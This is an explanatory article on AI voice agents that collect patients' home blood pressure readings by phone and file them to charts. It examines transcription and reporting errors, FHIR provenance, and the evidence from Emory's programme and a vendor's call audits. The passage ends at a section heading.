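# Clinician Review of Patient Data Collected by AI Voice Agents, and Safeguards for Writing It to Medical Charts

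## What do AI voice agents do in remote monitoring?

Remote patient monitoring means collecting health readings from patients outside the clinic so that a care team can act on them. A patient with high blood pressure might measure it at home with a cuff every morning, and a nurse or doctor uses the readings to decide whether to change her tablets. *How can I use remote patient monitoring?*, a patient guide from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), also lists devices for weight, blood sugar, heart rate and blood oxygen. High blood pressure (hypertension) is the obvious candidate for monitoring because it is common and few patients have it under control. The Peterson Health Technology Institute (PHTI), a US non-profit that assesses digital health products, reported in February 2026 that about 120 million American adults have the condition and only one in four has it under control.

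An AI voice agent is software that uses a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to hold a spoken conversation with a patient, usually by telephone. In remote monitoring, it can call a patient to ask for a blood pressure reading, as a nurse would. A nurse types the answer into the chart, the patient's electronic health record, which clinicians rely on as the official record. If the software enters the answer instead, that step is called write-back. Some calls need a person, for example when the reading is dangerously high, the patient mentions chest pain, or the software cannot understand her. Passing the call or the reading to a human clinician for such a reason is called escalation. Adams, Acosta and Rajpurkar (2025), in *How generative AI voice agents will transform medicine*, argue that escalation should happen automatically whenever a case is life-threatening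 or the agent is uncertain.

### Three routes for a home reading

A reading taken at home can reach the care team by upload, by typing or by speech.

Upload needs a connected device, such as a cuff that sends each measurement over a wireless link. *Telehealth & Remote Monitoring* (2025), a booklet from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare (the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people), defines remote monitoring solely in terms of upload. For remote physiologic monitoring, the category that includes blood pressure, Medicare requires the practice to collect the data electronically and upload them automatically. If a device has no link, the patient can type the readings instead, and HHS tells patients that they may have to enter them in a portal or an app. The patient can also read the display aloud to an agent, which records the number. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of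 Multimodal Conversational Agents for Health Data Registration* describes a pilot of two Portuguese-language agents, one for text and one for voice. Each can add, retrieve and delete records of blood pressure, heart rate, sleep, body fat and weight.

A blood pressure that a patient reads out over the phone does not count as remote physiologic monitoring under Medicare's wording. The law firm WSGR also interprets the rules as letting patients self-report data only for remote therapeutic monitoring, a related category that covers things like pain and whether patients take their medicine. The American Telemedicine Association has a broader definition of remote monitoring, quoted in LF AI & Data Foundation's *Conversational AI Technology and Remote Patient Monitoring (RPM)* (2023). It makes a medical device optional and lets patients report the data themselves, so a voice agent's calls qualify.

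The definitions also differ on who reviews the data. The Peterson Center on Healthcare (2025), a non-profit organisation that works on the cost and quality of American care, says that in physiologic monitoring the data go to a clinician "for review and action". The telemedicine association accepts review by "a care team and/or care processes", which seems to allow monitoring in which software reviews the data first and a person may never review them.

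Automatic upload, which Medicare requires, preserves the value the cuff measured, so anyone who later doubts the chart can check it against the original reading. A spoken reading gives the care team no such record. If the cuff shows 162 over 94, the patient may read that out, recall it from breakfast, or round it, and software then transcribes the speech and converts it to a number. The monitor may well store the reading, but it stays in the patient's home and the care team never receives a copy. If the health system records the call, the recording can confirm what the patient said but not what the cuff displayed. A patient who types the reading also copies it by hand, though she can at least see on the screen what she has entered.

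Whatever the route, the reading can enter the chart as a structured value, a narrative note, or both from the same telephone call. A structured value is a number in its own field, such as a systolic pressure (the upper figure, when the heart contracts) of 162 or a diastolic pressure (the lower figure, when it relaxes) of 94, with a date. A narrative note is prose, such as "patient says her pressure has been high since she ran out of tablets". Software can plot a structured value, compare it with a limit and count it in a report, so a wrong number can have consequences before anyone reads it. A note usually has no effect until someone reads it, but it can hold context, such as the missing tablets, that would help a clinician interpret the number.

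### Phone menus, voice agents and scribes

Automated telephone lines existed long before language models. A touch-tone system plays a recorded question, waits for the patient to press a key and moves to the next question in a fixed script. BiotechHunter's *Virtual Agent Feasibility in Oncology Patients (NTT Data)*, a registry entry for a trial at Duke University's cancer centre, gives the example of a line that can respond only to menu options, such as 1 for appointments and 2 for billing questions.

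A language-model agent composes its replies during the call. In the design that Adams and colleagues describe, a language model first summarises the patient's record and earlier conversations and lists tasks for the call. The agent then works through the list in whatever order the conversation allows, and it can stop to clear up an incomplete or contradictory answer. This flexibility is an advantage on a blood pressure call. The agent can ask whether the reading is from today and respond when the patient adds that she felt faint on the stairs, whereas a touch-tone line takes the digits she keys in, perhaps after checking that they fall in a plausible range.

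Agents that use a language model are less predictable than those that follow a fixed script. A clinic can read a script in full before the first call, and every patient hears the same words, but nobody can read in advance everything a language model will say. Adams and colleagues add that when a model's behaviour shifts over time, its outputs become harder to trace and reproduce, which matters when someone needs to work out how a particular number got into a chart.

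AI voice agents are different from AI scribes, although both combine speech recognition with a language model. An AI scribe listens to a visit between clinician and patient and drafts the clinical note. WSOC-TV's *How AI is improving care, reducing burnout in Charlotte’s healthcare systems*, a local television report from North Carolina, describes a scribe that all physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners at Novant Health can use. The clinician must review every note and any order for medication or a referral.

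A clinician who corrects a scribe's draft was in the room with the patient, so if the draft puts the pain in the wrong knee, she may remember which knee the patient pointed to. A clinician who reviews a voice agent's call took no part in it and has only what the software kept to check the entry against, which may be a recording, a transcript, a summary or just a number. Studies of how well clinicians correct scribes' drafts are therefore indirect evidence about voice agents, and they probably overestimate how well clinicians would catch a voice agent's errors.

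### What health systems use voice agents for in late 2026

Much of the reported use is administrative. Kayser (2026) reported in November, in *Amazon is giving its patient-facing AI agents more to do*, that Amazon Connect Health can now handle inbound patient calls by itself, letting a caller book an appointment, request a prescription refill and ask about parking without a transfer. According to Amazon, UC San Diego Health has cut about a minute from calls that averaged four minutes. Temple Health in Philadelphia has used the product since June to verify patients' identities on thousands of calls a week. Amazon says the agents give no clinical advice and transfer callers to staff if a concern is urgent or the caller is frustrated or asks for a person. Information from the call can go with the patient on transfer through a link to Epic, a widely used chart system.

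Catholic Health, on Long Island, started with an even narrower job, the help desk for its patient portal. About 5,000 people a month called it, many about problems like a forgotten password, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Eliminating patient hold times*. Voice agents now complete 64% of those calls without staff. Catholic Health has since moved on to its general inbound lines, which take roughly 600,000 calls a year, beginning with identity checks, triage (sorting callers by need) and routing. The account comes from a conference session that the health system shared with its vendor, Notable.

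Clinical calls differ because what the patient says can affect her treatment. Atrium Health, also in North Carolina, has an agent named Anna that calls patients with hypertension, as the agent in Emory Healthcare's blood pressure programme does. WSOC-TV reported that in a pilot Anna followed up with 15,000 patients over a couple of weeks, and that more than 600 of them, about 4%, received further nursing care. No clinic could easily find enough nurses to make that many calls in that time. The figure does not show how many of the remaining 14,000 or so patients also needed a nurse and did not get one.

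Duke Cancer Institute uses an agent on its nurse triage line, where patients call with problems and someone has to judge how urgent they are. Hughes (2026), in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, reported on 3 December that the institute is extending the agent to all eight of its locations, after a pilot in which the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds. This measures workload, but it matters more to patients whether the calls that needed to go directly to a nurse still did, which the figure doesn't show.

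Some agents do work that falls between the two kinds. Luma Health (2026), a vendor, announced agents that call or text patients before and after procedures such as colonoscopy, answer routine questions about preparation and send anything clinical to a nurse. Duke Health's *Virtual agent feasibility in oncology patients (Health Monitoring for Lung Cancer Patients)* describes the design of the trial at Duke's cancer centre, which randomly assigns people with lung cancer to a virtual or a human agent, who explains the monitoring devices by telephone. The patients then use the devices to measure their own weight and vital signs.

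Adams and colleagues rate scheduling and billing as low risk, preventive outreach and reminders as moderate, and medical advice, triage and decision support as high. They expect medical device rules to cover many of these agents. They don't include recording a blood pressure reading in any of these tiers. By itself, this task looks like outreach, but when a doctor changes a dose because of the reading, it should arguably rank no lower than decision support.

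Health systems also want these readings because insurers and government programmes score them on quality measures, which are standard calculations of how well they care for a group of patients. A common measure is the share of patients with hypertension whose latest reading of the year is below 140 over 90. A care gap is a patient without a qualifying result, either because the last reading was too high or because nobody took one. Where a measure's rules accept patient-reported readings, a short call that collects a reading of 132 over 80 closes the gap, while a reading of 162 over 94 leaves it open and creates work for a nurse. Calls can also help close screening gaps. Adams and colleagues cite a study in which an agent called patients about colorectal cancer tests, and 18.2% of Spanish speakers opted for a home test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers.

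Surveys give only a rough idea of how common these uses are. In December 2025, HIT Consultant's *KLAS Releases 2025 Healthcare AI Update* (2025) reported that only one of the organisations interviewed by the research firm KLAS was using "agentic AI", meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The examples from Duke, Temple and elsewhere suggest that this finding is already out of date. Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* describes a 2026 survey of 120 US health systems by the firm Eliciting Insights, in which 68% used AI for note-taking and 25% used administrative chatbots. There was no separate figure for voice agents. Asser (2026), in *Where AI Adoption Is Growing for Health Systems*, adds that half of the systems now use at least three AI applications, up from 30% a year earlier. AI scribes are now common,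 which helps explain why researchers know much more about them than about voice agents.

### How much autonomy does data collection involve?

PHTI's report classifies clinical AI by how much human oversight remains. Its example throughout is the treatment of high blood pressure.

| Level | Blood pressure example | Adoption and evidence, according to PHTI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | Standard care without AI decision support | – |
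| 1. Assistive | A device displays blood pressure trends; a clinician reviews them and decides whether to adjust medication | Most existing tools are at Level 1 or 2; in trials such tools improved adherence to guidelines and modestly lowered blood pressure |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | AI analyses the readings and recommends a change in medication, or escalates out-of-range values; a clinician must approve | As for Level 1 |
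| 3. Supervised autonomy | AI instructs the patient to change the dose under an approved algorithm; clinicians intervene only if a safety threshold is crossed | Limited in practice; pilots of autonomous coaching lowered blood pressure |
| 4. Full autonomy | AI starts and adjusts prescriptions without clinician oversight | Hypothetical; no product with clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration works without oversight |

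The scale is about prescribing, so placing data collection on it requires some inference. An agent that phones a patient for a reading and files it does not change the patient's treatment. If a clinician then reviews every value and decides what to do, the arrangement belongs at Level 1, with the agent replacing the device that displays the trend. If the software also escalates out-of-range values, it fits the Level 2 example.

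This is more complicated when the agent files readings directly to the chart and clinicians review only those the software flags. The software still can't prescribe, and the product would count as Level 2 at most on PHTI's scale. But the readings themselves get Level 3 oversight, in which clinicians step in only when a value crosses a threshold. The software applies that threshold to the number in the chart. If the patient's cuff showed 182 and the agent filed 128, the software wouldn't flag the reading, and a clinician who later opened the chart would see a patient who seemed to be doing well.

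## How does a spoken reading become a chart entry, and where can it go wrong?

A reading of 182 could turn into 128 at several points in a call. A typical call starts with an identity check. The agent then explains how to use the cuff, waits while the patient measures, and asks for the numbers. Speech recognition turns the patient's answer into text, and a language model extracts the systolic and diastolic values. The agent should read these back to the patient, compare them with a limit, ask about symptoms and escalate if necessary, and then write the entry to the chart. Each step relies on the one before, so an early mistake will usually reach the chart unless a later step checks for it.

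### Who answered, and what did they measure?

Sometimes a patient's husband answers the phone. If the agent asks for her name and date of birth, he probably knows both and may answer for her, thinking he is helping. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents on simulated calls, gives some idea of how unreliable the identity check can be. The systems it lists authenticated the caller in 60% to 92% of all calls, or 73% to 94% of calls that reached a proper end. These callers were not patients, and the figures don't show how often an agent would accept a husband's answers as his wife's, which is the more dangerous mistake here.

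Even when the right patient answers, the reading may be someone else's. *Home blood pressure monitoring* (2021), a position paper by European specialists, warns that one device may store measurements from different family members. A patient who scrolls through the memory to find this morning's reading may therefore read out her husband's.

Under the American Heart Association's guidelines, patients should take two readings a minute apart, twice a day for up to seven days, according to Mass General Brigham's *patients struggle to measure blood pressure at home*. That makes as many as 28 readings. A voice agent that asks for today's blood pressure collects one or two of them.

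An agent can tell the patient to put the cuff on her bare upper arm, but it can't check over the telephone that she did. For *The reliability of patient blood pressure self-assessments*, Nessler, Krztoń-Królewiecka and colleagues (2023) filmed 100 people with hypertension using their own devices, then took another measurement with a calibrated one. If the cuff is badly placed, the patient accurately reports a wrong number, and nothing later in the call checks for this error.

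The number may also be old. *Factors associated with home blood pressure monitoring practices among patients with hypertension* surveyed 275 people in Putrajaya, Malaysia, who had a monitor at home. Of these, 21% had last used it a week or more earlier, yet 90% recalled their latest reading. So a patient who is busy when the agent calls may well answer from memory, with a reading that could be a week old. If the agent asks only "what's your blood pressure?", it will probably file the answer under today's date. Asking when the patient took the reading helps. Asking for a new reading during the call helps more, if the agent lets the patient rest first and stays quiet while the cuff inflates.

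### How often do patients misreport their readings?

Estimates of misreporting depend a good deal on whether researchers counted readings or patients. *Challenges in Blood Pressure Self-Measurement* cites earlier studies in which reporting bias affected up to 50% of all self-measurements. *Testing Optical Character Recognition of Home Blood Pressure Measurements, a Randomized Trial* (Strom, Khader and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which half of the patients reported results that differed from the values in the monitor's memory. A patient who gets one reading in twenty wrong counts fully towards the second figure and hardly at all towards the first.

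A small trial from 1999 supports the milder version but also shows that the errors are not random. *Reliability of Self-Reported Blood Pressure Measurements* (Apgar, 2000) summarises the trial, in which Johnson and colleagues asked 29 patients to measure their blood pressure three times a day for a week and write the results in a diary, while the monitor stored every measurement. Most diary entries matched the stored values, and the averages did not differ significantly. But mistakes were more common when the pressure was high. Twelve of the 29 patients wrote down a systolic pressure below 140 at least once when their pressure was uncontrolled. The opposite error was rarer, and patients recorded only 3.6% of the controlled systolic readings as 140 or more.

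Some of this was selection, as 23 of the patients took extra measurements and chose which one to record, although they did not consistently choose the lowest systolic value. Others wrote down numbers that the monitor had never produced, which was more common than leaving a reading out. The percentages are rough because there were only 29 patients, and a paper diary gives people more time to choose than a telephone call does. Still, a patient measuring alone can take several readings before the agent calls and report the one she prefers.

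Patients also round their readings, which is a more innocent problem. In *Assessing the reliability of self-reported weight for the management of heart failure*, Steventon, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017) analysed 114,867 weights that 707 American patients had keyed into an automated telephone line. If people report exactly, about 20% of weights should end in 0 or 5, but 38.6% did. They took the excess, 18.6% of all readings, as the share affected by rounding. The odds of a weight being a multiple of five also rose by 0.2% a day, which compounds to roughly 40% over the six months of the trial.

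In heart failure, a gain of two pounds can matter because it may be fluid. A patient who rounds to the nearest five pounds would report a rise from 143 to 147 as no change, and a rise from 142 to 143 as a jump from 140 to 145. Rounding a blood pressure by a few points usually does less harm, unless the reading is close to a limit. The trial is only indirect evidence about speech, since these patients pressed keys. But if people round when they have to press every digit, they presumably also round when they can say "about one forty".

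### How well do speech systems capture spoken numbers?

Speech recognition is usually measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and invented words divided by the number of words the person said. Good systems now score below 5% on standard tests. *Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven widely used systems on harder material, including recordings degraded to imitate telephone lines. Unrehearsed conversation was apparently a bigger problem than the telephone. For English sentences read aloud, the average error rate rose from 4.1% to 10.4% with the encoding used on landlines and internet calls, and to 5.2% with the one used by older mobile networks. For English conversation, it was already 19.9% on the original audio, and the telephone encodings raised it only to 20.5% and 22.9%.

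When Tay and colleagues inserted short, noise-filled pauses between fragments of conversation, the English error rate rose sharply to 87.6%. The noise was artificial, so the rate on real calls will probably differ, but patients do tend to stop halfway through reading a display, perhaps with a television on in the background.

Pauses also cause problems for turn detection, which is how the software judges when the patient has finished speaking. Adams and colleagues call current methods fragile and prone to interrupting people. If a patient says "a hundred and", looks for her glasses, and then adds "sixty-two", an agent that takes the pause for the end of her answer could record 100, which is a plausible blood pressure. Tay and colleagues warn that when speech breaks off in the middle of a word or sentence, the recogniser may complete it with likely words that nobody said. They also find that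 utterances of fewer than six words often lead to wrong or invented text, and a blood pressure reading such as "one fifty over eighty-two" is that short.

A word error rate doesn't show which words were wrong, though. If the software drops an "um" from a ten-word answer, or hears "fifteen" for "fifty", the rate is 10% either way. *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* (2026) examines how different kinds of recognition error affected voice agents that had to operate software. The agent's action failed after 35 of 104 transcripts with a number error (34%), compared with 19 of 201 with an error in a function word such as "the" (9%). The most common fault in the final output was a wrong value in an otherwise well-formed action. In a blood pressure call, the agent would open the chart correctly and choose the right field, but enter the wrong number. The categories overlap, and the tasks were not medical,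 so the percentages don't carry over to patients.

Numbers are difficult partly because the rest of the sentence does so little to help. A recogniser that is unsure whether it heard "tablet" or "table" can use the context, but "my pressure is one fifteen" and "my pressure is one fifty" are equally good English. *Automated Evaluation of Standardized Dementia Screening Tests* (2022), which recorded 30 patients, identified numbers and counting as a particular weakness of recognisers built for general language. The technology has changed a lot since then, but reports from other industries describe similar failures:

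- *SpeakPay* (2026) adapted Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, to spoken payments in Nepali. This raised the share of numerals it got exactly right from zero to 73.9%, but 25 of the 60 test utterances still had one wrong numeral, often with a zero too many or too few.
- *Auto Review* (2025) dealt with telephone calls to verify insurance benefits, where transcripts lost or gained digits in long numbers.
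- *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents in telecoms and retail frequently misrecognised telephone numbers, even when callers gave them in the format the agent had asked for.

Long account numbers and Nepali payments are harder to transcribe than a three-digit blood pressure in English, so these studies are better evidence of the kinds of error than of how often they would occur in patient monitoring.

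Speech recognition may be least accurate for the patients who most need monitoring. Tay and colleagues explain that older voices can be quieter, breathier, hoarser and slower. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) reports that systems still often do worse with older adults and with speakers whose accents or dialects are not "standard", and that Whisper was less accurate for older adults with dementia. *The Multicultural Medical Assistant* (2025) reports substantially higher error rates in medical speech with a Nigerian accent. It also notes that the usual scoring counts transcribing "amoxicillin" as "ampicillin" as one simple substitution, although they are different antibiotics.

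There seems to be no published figure for how often a current voice agent records the wrong blood pressure when an older or accented patient reads it out by telephone. *WER is Unaware* (2025) has the closest setting. It examines how transcription errors distort clinical meaning in 21 real calls that a language-model agent made to patients after cataract surgery. But these calls were not a test of spoken blood pressures, and 21 would be too few to estimate the rate of an error that might occur once in a hundred.

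### Checks before the agent files the reading

An agent can check a number before using it by testing whether it is plausible and by asking the patient to confirm it. *Design, Development, and Evaluation of Multimodal Conversational Agents for Health Data Registration* did both. Its agents accepted systolic values from 70 to 250 and diastolic values from 30 to 140, and asked again if a number fell outside these ranges. The voice agent also repeated the values and waited for the patient to confirm them before storing them. Three of the six people who used it hesitated or had difficulty, mostly with how to phrase things, but several liked being able to verify the data. The researchers didn't count entry errors in this pilot, so we don't know how many the checks prevented. They acknowledge that a wrong value within the range will still go into the record if the user confirms it.

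The agent then compares the numbers with a clinical limit and asks about symptoms. Symptoms can get lost because the extraction step looks for values to put in particular fields. If the patient says "one fifty over eighty-two, and I had to sit down on the stairs again", there are fields for the two numbers but perhaps none for having to sit down. A direct question about dizziness or chest pain makes this less likely, but the speech recognition then has to distinguish "I do" from "I don't". *When Does an ASR Error Matter?* reports that errors in negation had the highest failure rate of all, with 20 failures after 42 errors.

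Escalation works only if the number is right and the symptom is not lost during extraction. Escalating whenever the agent's confidence is low should help with mumbled answers and bad phone lines. It will help less when the speech recogniser produces a fluent, ordinary sentence with the wrong number, because confidence may still be high.

### When "one fifty" becomes 115

Suppose a patient's cuff shows 150 over 82. She says "one fifty over eighty-two", but the software transcribes "one fifteen over eighty-two". "Fifty" and "fifteen" differ in little more than the stress and the final "n", so the mistake is easy to make on a telephone line. The language model extracts 115 and 82, which are both plausible and below a limit of 140 over 90. The patient mentions no symptoms, so the agent files the reading and the software alerts no one.

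Her chart now shows a falsely normal reading, one that looks safe although the true value would have called for action. The entry may also close her care gap, which could take her off the list of people to call again.

In the opposite error, the cuff shows 115 and the agent records 150. The software flags the reading, and a nurse rings the patient, asks her to measure again, and finds the mistake within minutes. This takes some time and may worry the patient, but does little other harm. Staff are less likely to check a falsely normal reading, so a clinic that counts only the errors its nurses come across will find mostly the harmless ones. It may then conclude that its agent's errors are mostly false alarms.

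Looking at the chart doesn't help much either. A systolic pressure of 115 is unremarkable, especially in someone who has just started a new tablet. The clinician may remember that the patient had 150 at her last visit, but the setting could explain the difference. *Examining the effectiveness of telemonitoring with routinely acquired blood pressure data* notes that blood pressure tends to be higher in clinical settings than at home, which doctors call the white coat effect. A second program that checks the entry against the transcript will find that they match, because the transcript also contains "one fifteen". This happened in *Auto Review*, where errors in the call transcripts led the second-stage check to approve incorrect values.

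A read-back could catch the error while the patient is still on the line. The agent says that it has 115 over 82, she says no, and it asks again. But if the agent says "one fifteen", she may hear "one fifty" and agree, because she can confuse the two as easily as the software can. "One, one, five" is much safer. *EVA-Bench* also found that all the models it tested mispronounced details such as codes and numbers, sometimes dropping or adding digits, so the patient might confirm a different number from the one the agent stored. She may also not be paying attention by the end of a long call. Even if she objects, the agent may not correct the error. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* reports that agents often fail to recover from a recognition error, and that recovery takes more than one turn.

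Patients can also photograph the monitor's display instead of reading it aloud. Strom and colleagues tested this with 50 patients, who sent readings by text message for one week and as photographs for another. Their software located the display and read the digits. It rejected 17.9% of the photographs, mostly for blur, glare or shadow, and made seven errors in the rest, an accuracy of 98.3%. Patients sent an average of 11.3 photographs and 12 texts out of a possible 14 each, a difference that was not statistically significant.

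In the example, the photograph would show 150 and the agent's entry 115, and a simple comparison would flag the mismatch. The comparison would also catch a number the patient had misread or made up, which a read-back cannot catch because she would confirm it. The date and time stored with the picture can also reveal an old reading. But the patient needs a smartphone, she can withhold a reading she doesn't like, and even a sharp photograph of the monitor doesn't show whose arm was in the cuff or whether the cuff was in the right place.

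### What should the chart entry contain?

Whether anyone can reconstruct such an error later depends on what the agent writes along with the number. Many chart systems exchange data using FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from HL7, an organisation that develops data standards for health care. In FHIR a blood pressure is an "Observation", a record with a fixed set of fields. A separate record called Provenance can state where the Observation came from. For the call above, a well-formed entry might look like this:

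| Part of the entry | What it would hold | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Systolic and diastolic pressure as two coded numbers with units | Software can compare and plot them |
| Time | When the patient measured, and separately when the entry became available | Reveals last week's reading given today |
| Method and device | Automatic cuff at home, with the model if known | Separates home readings from clinic ones |
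| Performer | The patient, or the relative who took the measurement | Shows that no clinician measured it |
| Status | Preliminary, until a clinician has reviewed it | Warns that nobody has verified the number |
| Provenance | The voice agent and its version, the time of recording, and a link to the call recording or photograph | Lets someone trace 115 back to "one fifty" |

The patient and the voice agent belong in different parts of the record. In R4, a widely used version of FHIR, the performer of an Observation can be a patient, a relative, a clinician or an organisation, but not software. The device field is for the instrument that took the measurement, which is the cuff. The agent only recorded the number, so it fits best in Provenance, which allows software and can give it a role such as "enterer".

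The status field accepts only a few codes. "Preliminary" means that the data may be incomplete or unverified, and "final" means that the observation is complete. When a clinic has to correct a filed reading, "amended" marks a final entry that someone has changed, and "entered in error" marks an entry that should never have been made. A clinic that wants review before filing could have the agent write every value as preliminary and let a nurse change it to final. If the agent writes "final" straight away, a clinician can't tell from the status that nobody has checked the number.

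FHIR's basic rules for vital signs require a status, a category, the patient, a time and a code for the type of measurement, but not a performer, a method or a Provenance record. An agent can therefore file 115 over 82 as a final reading with today's date, and the entry can pass every technical test without showing that the number came from a telephone call.

HL7's security labels, which software can attach to any FHIR record, include the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted") for data that AI produced. HL7 has also been developing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, on combining such a label with Provenance to show which system was involved and what it did. The label fits a diagnosis suggested by a model better than a spoken blood pressure, where the patient asserts the number and the AI transcribes it. The security labels also include a code for patient-reported data, and a reading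 from a voice agent arguably needs both codes, because either the patient or the software could have got it wrong.

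## How accurate are the readings and notes that AI puts in charts?

A researcher could measure how often a voice agent files a wrong blood pressure by comparing the chart with the readings stored in patients' monitors. Johnson and colleagues did this for paper diaries in 1999, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison for a voice agent. The direct evidence is a conference abstract from Emory Healthcare, whose programme aimed to raise a quality score, and a vendor's tests of its own product. More research exists on AI scribes, but it is only indirect evidence about voice agents.

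### The Emory blood pressure programme

Automated telephone calls collected blood pressure readings before language models existed. In a University of Michigan programme, patients measured their blood pressure at home and entered the result on a touch-tone telephone, which avoided speech recognition errors such as hearing "fifty" as "fifteen".

Emory, a health system in Atlanta, lets patients say their blood pressure reading instead. It worked with Guidehealth, which sells AI-based outreach and care management, and the team presented its results at an American Heart Association conference in September 2025 (summarised in HealthDay, 2025). Over ten weeks, the programme contacted 2,000 patients with an open care gap for blood pressure control and asked them for a recent reading or had them take one during the call. The readings went into the chart, and a clinician reviewed them before the team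 submitted them as evidence that the gaps were closed.

The percentages below are the team's, and multiplying them through gives the approximate number of patients at each step.

| Step | Reported share | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Open care gap | – | 2,000 |
| Reached | 85% | 1,700 |
| Completed the call | 67% of those reached | 1,139 |
| Took a compliant reading | 60% | 683, or 1,020 if the 60% refers to everyone reached |
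| Met the blood pressure threshold | 68% of those with a compliant reading | 465, or 694 |

The team also reports closing 1,939 care gaps, which is more than these calls can explain. Even if all 1,700 patients reached had given a good reading, the calls would have closed only 1,700 gaps, at one per patient. The reported percentages imply that the calls closed 465 to 694 gaps, or roughly a quarter to a third of the total. The rest must have been closed in other ways, possibly through the text messages, staff calls and clinic visit records that the programme also used.

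The total may also cover a larger group of patients. HealthDay reports that the score improved by 17 percentage points. If 1,939 closed gaps produced that improvement, the measure covered about 11,400 patients (1,939 divided by 0.17), but this is a guess at how the figures are related. Either way, the main result, a rise from one star to four on Medicare's rating for blood pressure control, came from the whole campaign, and the voice agent's share of it is unknown.

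None of these figures measures accuracy. Nobody checked the readings against a reference, such as the monitor's memory or a nurse's measurement, although HealthDay describes the programme as enabling their "collection and validation". The clinicians' review could not replace such a check, because a wrong number can look plausible.

A fair number of wrong entries could go unnoticed in results like these. In the lower estimate, 683 patients gave a reading, and 218 of the readings were too high. If one in twenty patients whose cuff showed a high pressure had a falsely normal reading in the chart, then about 229 patients really had a high reading, and 11 of them are among the 465 apparent successes. Without those errors, the success rate would have been about 66% instead of 68%. Nobody would notice such a small difference in the results, but 11 patients might miss a change of treatment they needed.

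The study was also retrospective, had no control group and had not gone through peer review. The lack of a control group is a serious problem because the team chose patients with an open gap, which in many cases means their last reading was high. Blood pressure varies from day to day, so some of these patients would have had a lower reading the next time, whoever asked for it. The white coat effect works in the same direction.

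According to the abstract, the cost per reading was also 88.7% lower. This is plausible because software costs less than nurses' time, but the study had no comparable group of patients whom only nurses called. Reported patient satisfaction was above 90%, but this covers only completed calls and so excludes anyone who hung up.

The people who evaluated the programme had a stake in it. One author, McKay Crowley, works for Guidehealth, according to HealthDay. The lead author, Tina-Ann Kerr Thompson of Emory, directs the population health collaborative that Emory Healthcare (2024) announced with the company. Emory invested $10 million in Guidehealth three months before the conference. According to Metro Atlanta CEO's *Guidehealth Receives $10 Million Investment from Emory Healthcare* (2025), the company planned to use the money to add services, including AI that helps with self-reported blood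 pressure readings.

No full paper seems to have followed, but the result is still repeated. For example, the programme for a 2026 conference session, NCQA's *Improving quality and stars in the digital age*, credits AI voice agents with helping to drive the rise from one star to four. NCQA maintains the blood pressure measure.

### How Star Ratings reward closed gaps

Emory's rise in stars was worth money because of how Medicare pays private insurers. The government pays these insurers to cover people on Medicare through Medicare Advantage plans. CMS scores each plan on several dozen measures and combines the scores into a Star Rating from one to five. Plans with at least four stars receive bonuses, and a health system may get a share through its contract with the insurer.

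A health plan can cheaply improve its blood pressure score by telephoning people whose care gap is only a missing reading. Some of them will turn out to have had their blood pressure under control all along, so the plan gets credit for it even though their health hasn't changed.

Emory and Guidehealth said they aimed to lower costs and improve their score by "rapidly moving to 4 Star or higher quality performance" (Fierce Healthcare, *Emory Healthcare, Guidehealth ink partnership to scale up value-based care*). In 2024 they spent a few months closing various care gaps for a panel of 27,000 patients. The number of measures on which the panel scored above four stars rose from one to six, according to Metro Atlanta CEO.

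The incentive does some good, since a call made to raise the score can still find a patient who needs treatment. On the figures above, 220 to 330 of Emory's patients gave a reading over the limit. They probably had the most to gain from the call, because a nurse could then follow up on their blood pressure, even though their readings added nothing to the score.

However, the measure also rewards falsely normal readings and gives staff a financial reason, as well as a medical one, to recheck high readings. If a clinic repeats only the high readings, some may come in under the limit the second time, but falsely normal readings will go uncorrected. The clinic's results will then make its patients' blood pressure look better than it is, even if nobody intended this.

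### A vendor's audits of live calls

Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents telephone patients for health systems and insurers, has published something closer to an error rate. *Perfecting Human—AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (Mukherjee, Sanz Ausin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's software fills in a form. During the call, one process works out which question the patient is answering and proposes a value. After the call, another process proposes values from the whole transcript, which helps if the patient corrected herself later. The software then chooses between the two values or marks the field as unresolved.

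The company's reviewers rechecked every field for a random 2.5% of calls. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected 0.117% and 0.17% of the fields. At least one field was wrong in 0.58% of calls in one period and 0.44% in the other. If 0.5% of calls in Atrium Health's pilot had a wrong field, about 75 of the 15,000 patients would have an error in their records.

These rates are low, but they don't measure how often a blood pressure is wrong, because the forms also contain names, telephone numbers, preferences and answers to questions. If most fields are easy, a high error rate for the few difficult ones would hardly affect the average. The reviewers also had only the call to check against, so a reading that the patient misreported would pass the audit.

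Mukherjee and colleagues also report that, on real calls, the company's own speech recogniser got 0.5% of medication names and numbers wrong, compared with 4.2% for the commercial one it used before. A blood pressure reading has two numbers, so if the 0.5% applied to each number separately, the recogniser would get about 1% of readings wrong. The agent would catch some of these errors by asking the patient to clarify or confirm the value. The company requires confirmation for "high-stakes" fields, such as names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medication names and dates. It is unclear whether these fields include blood pressure.

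Of the audited calls with errors, 60% had a problem in speech recognition or in how the software's parts worked together. The other 40% had a fault in the extraction step, which put the wrong value in a field or missed one. Better speech recognition would therefore still leave many errors.

The paper gives an even lower error rate for "labs and vitals", which includes blood pressure, at 0.01% in one table and 0.005% in another. The company classed all of these errors as harmless, which suggests its reviewers were judging how the agent responded to the value it heard. An agent that hears 115 and reassures the patient has responded correctly to what it heard, even if her cuff showed 150.

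Some of the paper's other claims go further than its data. In a remote monitoring programme for 5,590 older adults with kidney disease, call completion rose from 46.2% to 62.4% after a welcome call from the agent. The paper says that this engagement led to more reliable blood pressure monitoring, but it gives results only for how long patients stayed on the line and how many completed the call, not for their blood pressure readings.

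### What did the 307,000 simulated calls test?

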